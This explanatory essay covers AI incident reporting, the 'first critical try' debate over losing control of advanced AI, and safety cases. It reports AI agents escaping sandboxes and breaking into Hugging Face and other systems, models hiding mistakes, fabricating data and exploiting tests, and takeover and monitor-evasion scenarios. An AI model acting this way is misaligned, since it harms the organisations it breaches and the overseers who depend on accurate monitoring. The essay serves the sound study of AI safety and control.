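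People may learn little even from honest and complete reports. TechRadar notes that Anthropic mainly blamed its incidents on operational failures and faults in the software around the model. In one set of cases, test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. Repeated reports of the same mistake add almost nothing to the first. Health care offers a discouraging precedent. Hospitals in many countries copied aviation's reporting systems, and Carl Macrae, who studies safety in both fields, argued in 2016 that they had put too much effort into collecting reports and too little into investigating them.

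Some people think publicity will do more than any law. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, praises two small organisations that published separate accounts of the same incident in November. One had been testing AI agents, which tried to get into parts of the other's website that were closed to them. No law required either organisation to publish. Neely thinks both stayed honest because each was certain the other would tell its side. He compares them to the insurers who funded ship inspections in the nineteenth century, before governments regulated the industry.

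This can work only if the victim notices. PYMNTS reports that some organisations that AI models broke into during the summer of 2026 never noticed the intrusion. In those cases, only the developer had a record of the failure, and it could decide whether anyone else learned of it.

Lawmakers can require reports of serious incidents and let people report lesser ones voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, and considers both thresholds for mandatory reporting and channels for voluntary reports. In American aviation, airlines must notify investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents, and pilots can report lesser mistakes to NASA in confidence. A similar system for AI could require a report whenever an agent reaches an outside system and let employees report near misses confidentially.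 Protecting those employees would be hard. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity by removing the name, airline and date from a report, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an engineer's colleagues might recognise an incident, and the person who reported it, from a single paragraph.

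## The dispute over AI failures that allow no second attempt

An incident report helps only people who can try again. SpaceX lost three Falcon 1 rockets before reaching orbit with the fourth. It could keep trying because nobody was on board and it could still pay for another launch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about advanced AI for two decades, argues that humanity could have no chance to correct its mistake and try again after it first loses control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

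### The first critical try

In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making an AI act as its developers intend. A try is critical if the AI is capable enough to kill everyone, or to defeat every attempt to correct it, should it turn against people. He accepted that developers could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand. His argument is that this may not be enough:

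1. Developers can safely experiment only on an AI that could not defeat them.
2. If such an AI reasons well, it can work out that it would lose, so it has a motive to behave.
3. Once an AI could win, that motive disappears, and many other conditions of the experiments change too.
4. If the safeguards fail then, nobody will be left in a position to repair them.

Yudkowsky compares this to trusting someone with money. Someone who can be trusted with ten dollars may still steal a billion, because they can judge when stealing is worth the risk.

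In 2026 he complained that critics kept attacking the claim that experiments on weaker systems teach nothing, which he said he had never made. He suggested calling the problem "irretrievability" to prevent the confusion. He also said the argument doesn't require a sudden catastrophe, because a failure can unfold gradually but still too fast for anyone to rebuild the defences.

### Two lost spacecraft

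Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with two NASA missions to Mars. Viking 1 landed there in July 1976. Its engineers could not visit it, so they had designed it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery by discharging it to a minimum voltage instead of for a fixed time. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but never regained contact.

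A method of correcting faults is useful only against faults that leave the method working. A plan to retrain or shut down a dangerous AI therefore depends on the AI being unable to interfere with the process.

Mars Observer cost $813 million and left Earth in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser had slowly leaked past valves during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the spacecraft prepared its engine. They could not be sure because the spacecraft's transmitter was off at the time. NASA understood the chemistry and had experience of earlier probes, but its ground tests had not reproduced eleven months of weightless flight.

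The Viking loss is the weaker example, because the mistake was made on Earth and a test on a copy of the lander's computer might have caught it. Mars Observer is closer to what Yudkowsky fears, but the investigators criticised NASA for relying too heavily on equipment designed for Earth-orbiting satellites, and engineers can learn to avoid that.

Yudkowsky also chose both cases because they ended in failure. Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, landed successfully and ran for more than six years, although it was designed to last 90 days. The Space Launch System also worked on its first flight. Engineers can therefore succeed at something new without a second chance. Yudkowsky replies that they do so by choosing projects whose science they already understand, and that nobody understands the inside of an AI model nearly as well as NASA understood fuel and vacuum. His case therefore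 depends at least as much on how poorly people understand AI as on how many attempts they get.

NASA did get another attempt. Mars Global Surveyor reached Mars in 1997 with copies of most of the lost instruments.

### Problems that nobody sees

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) starts from the ordinary engineering loop, in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks humanity will probably survive if that loop works for AI, so he wants researchers to concentrate on the ways it could fail. This advice about where to direct effort does not show that failure is likely.

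Two possible causes were already well known: a sudden jump in capability, and an AI that behaves well to deceive its overseers. Wentworth added some that require neither. For example, fixing visible problems can hide the rest. If a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages, they may write programs that fail silently. Wentworth sees the same danger in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The training removes faults that raters notice and can favour those they overlook.

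Problems can also stay hidden because nobody knows to look for them. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. It works, and the plans spread, but nobody has asked whether the generator can easily be turned into a bomb. Asking an AI what else to worry about helps only if people can check the answer. A medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder would have no easy way to tell whether a warning about an explosion was true. Other harms appear too slowly for testing to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its damage to people's brains became clear only after decades of use.

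To the objection that organisations have always hidden problems and humanity has survived, Wentworth replies that human extinction was hard to bring about with 20th-century technology. A stronger objection is that trial and error can be useful without finding every problem. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and testing has an 80% chance of revealing each one in time for developers to fix it. If each remaining flaw has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, testing cuts the overall risk from 40% to about 10%. But if each remaining flaw is certain to cause a disaster, testing cuts the risk only from 100% to 89%.

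There is some evidence of the hiding that worries Wentworth. Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, described the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. OpenAI found them, so they were not completely hidden. Its new training guidelines also address the problem, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines recommend penalising models that exploit their test environments, which could teach them to do it less visibly. But they also recommend keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. A model then gains nothing in training by disguising that reasoning, so monitors are more likely to be able to read it.

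### Learning from smaller failures

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could cause a catastrophe. In "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022), he accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims: that developers must succeed on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing from failures before it. Christiano expected researchers to get "a lot of feedback about what works". For example, they can build small models that fail in a particular way and test remedies on them. But he also warned that nothing would force companies to solve the problem before building more powerful systems. He thought this made the task much harder for institutions, but not so much harder scientifically.

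Christiano thinks trial and error has limits. In an essay that Wentworth quotes, he gives the example of a voter called Bob. A campaigner can learn by experiment what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, but they may not be able to measure an AI's most important effects quickly.

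Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, argued that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. Developers would then catch the early attempts and have some chances to improve their methods. In "On first critical tries in AI alignment", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argued that people can still learn from failures short of catastrophe, and that they might even catch an AI trying to take over and learn from that. He also noted that a critical try happens only if AI systems get into a position to take over, which people might be able to prevent.

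Surviving one critical try would not end the danger, since developers would go on to build other systems. If each of 100 systems carried a 1% risk of irretrievable failure, the chance of avoiding any such failure would be 37%. To stay safe indefinitely, people would have to learn to reduce the risk fast enough. If the first system carried a 10% risk and every later one carried half the risk of the one before, the chance of never failing would be about 81%. But if the risk fell only to 10% divided by the system's number (5% for the second, 3.3% for the third), a system would eventually fail, because the sum of those risks grows without limit.

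### The AI's first try

An AI that tried to take over would also be attempting it for the first time. It could not fully test its plan against real defences, so it might fail for the same kinds of reasons as Mars Observer.

A related objection is that every war is a single attempt for both sides. Yudkowsky had used the fall of France in 1940 as an example of a defence that allowed no second try. But Germany took just as big a gamble by attacking, and it succeeded. Knowing that a project allows only one attempt helps people judge how bad failure would be, but not how likely it is.

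This is a good answer to the claim that the lack of a second attempt is enough to make disaster likely, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. An AI might be able to wait until its chances were good, and one AI's defeat would not necessarily stop others from trying. If ten attempts each had a 10% chance of success, and people learned nothing from the ones they defeated, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. People would probably learn a lot, though, provided they recognised them as attempts to take over.

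An AI may also misjudge its chances and act too early. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 misjudged the scorer they were trying to satisfy, so capable models sometimes take drastic action on a false belief. But people cannot count on stronger models to keep making such helpful mistakes.

### Gradual adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that everything will depend on a single moment. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt a technology much more slowly than researchers improve it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences, and a company will not let an AI make important decisions until the AI has done well at minor ones.

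They apply this to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips pursues that goal at the expense of everything else, including people. They argue that someone would first have to trust the AI with enough power to do this. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what it can reach and control. People can restrict that power and monitor how an AI uses it even if they cannot align the AI perfectly. Since some failures will still happen, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to limit the damage and recover. Many separate defences contribute to resilience, such as an email provider's filter, which can stop a fraudulent message whichever AI model wrote it.

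The breach of July 2026 shows a weakness in the argument from gradual adoption. Slow adoption does not protect against a system that does harm before anyone adopts it. No customer had adopted the research model that most of the agents ran on, and the agents took access that nobody had granted them. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warned in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

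The incident better supports the argument for resilience, since Hugging Face stopped the attack in two days without knowing whose agents were responsible. That is encouraging as long as defenders can keep up with attackers, but the superintelligence Yudkowsky describes would overwhelm them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is a realistic prospect, partly because they expect people to use AI to strengthen their defences.

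### How far do lessons transfer?

Yudkowsky and his critics agree that people can learn from weaker systems. They disagree about how far those lessons will apply to stronger ones. A simple formula shows why more testing may not settle this. The chance that a safeguard will work on a stronger system is

*tw* + (1 − *t*)*b*

Here *w* is the chance that the safeguard works on weaker systems, *t* is the chance that those results also hold for the stronger system, and *b* is the chance that the safeguard works on the stronger system if those results do not hold. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and tests have shown beyond doubt that the safeguard works on weaker systems, so *w* is 1. Someone who puts *t* at 0.9 will then be 95% confident that the safeguard will work on the stronger system. Someone who puts *t* at 0.3 will be only 65% confident, and further tests on weaker systems cannot change that, so they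 need evidence about *t*.

Each new generation of models can provide some evidence about whether lessons from weaker models transfer to stronger ones. Before training a stronger model, a developer could record how well it expects its existing safeguards to work, and later publish the results. Accurate forecasts across several large jumps in capability would be evidence that the lessons transfer.

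Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and see whether others can find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model and not examine its training data or internal workings, failed. The experiment showed that auditors with enough access can find a hidden objective, but the model was not more capable than the people examining it.

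None of this can test the critical step itself, and someone who doubts that lessons transfer may still expect steady improvement before it. If doubters give an 80% chance to another year without a major surprise and optimists give it 90%, a quiet year should raise an undecided person's confidence in the optimists only from 50% to 53%. A major surprise, such as a trusted safeguard failing on a new model, should lower it to 33%. A failure of transfer would therefore be stronger evidence than a success, and it would be best to discover one while people can still correct the system.

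#### Two readings of 2026

The optimists can point out that the agents of 2026 misbehaved while they were still easy to investigate. The agents wrote down their plans and motives, much as Marks would have hoped. OpenAI reports that it turned observed failures into tests, and that improving a model's results on those tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors, the monitors raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

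Some of the causes were also ordinary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, called this partly an "OpenAI-specific problem" and blamed very bad security and sloppy training. His comments appear in a New York Times investigation, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. If he is right, more careful companies could avoid many such failures without any breakthrough.

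The pessimists can answer that people failed to use the warnings they had. DT Next describes two employees who told OpenAI executives, months before the breach, that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to have the models ready on time. When OpenAI repaired its systems in early July, agents escaped by another route within a day. Kokotajlo thought other AI companies were not much better, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed escapes from tests.

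The agents were trying to pass an evaluation, so their openness is weak evidence of how an AI would behave if it wanted to escape correction permanently. The September escape tested the monitors better than the replay did, because it came by a new route. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, but according to California, the run continued for two hours.

The incidents support Marks's claim that bad behaviour can appear before models are good at hiding it, but they do not show that it always will. OpenAI may have better evidence from its largest planned training run, which it put on hold in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company was first using smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. If OpenAI published the predictions it made about the large run from the smaller ones, outsiders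 could see how well the lessons from the smaller runs applied to it.

### Safety cases

When a failure would allow no second attempt, the developer has to argue beforehand that it will not happen. Engineers in several industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

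On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a reinforcement-learning run on its most advanced models. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for doubting that lessons transfer.

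Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of training would answer for safety in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch, engineers had to prove that flying was dangerous. But the reviewers would all work for the company, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens when people use the model.

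#### Evidence without a disaster

Other industries have built their safety cases partly on past disasters. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes and cannot cause catastrophes to build one, but they can make parts of their systems fail on purpose. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes having teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

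These sandbox trials resemble NASA's test to failure of the Space Launch System's fuel tank, except that their results depend on the ability and effort of the model being tested. A sandbox that holds against today's strongest model may not hold against the next one, and a model that wanted to escape later might not try its hardest in the test.

OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if 5% of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all three at once, such as a model with exact information about how OpenAI monitors it, about one attack in 170 gets through. The main and backup navigation units on the first Ariane 5 also failed together from a shared cause.

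Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the established methods will work for advanced AI until scientists understand it better. Engineers first draw a boundary around the system and specify its operating conditions. They usually consider harm from its intended use rather than from an adversary. The July breach shows why each step is difficult for AI agents. The agents turned a service for supplying software into a message board, left the environment OpenAI had prepared for them, and acted as adversaries themselves.

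A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but an official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared the case had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and they relied on that record instead of using the safety case to test their assumption.

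#### When to require a case

On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each one, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To decide when a model is near a threshold, OpenAI suggested combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore use such reasoning to make a model much more capable without moving it closer to the threshold on this measure.

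The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI chose this criterion because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A developer would therefore have to show that its monitors will work on a model it has not yet built, using evidence from models that are easier to monitor.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Yudkowsky would agree, since he thinks good engineers refuse projects that are far beyond their understanding. He believes building superintelligence with anything like today's methods is such a project, while OpenAI hopes to gather enough evidence to proceed one step at a time. In 2026 the company showed it was willing to hold back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But it had already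 trained and tested that model, and an AI able to defeat all correction could do so before anyone decided whether to release it.
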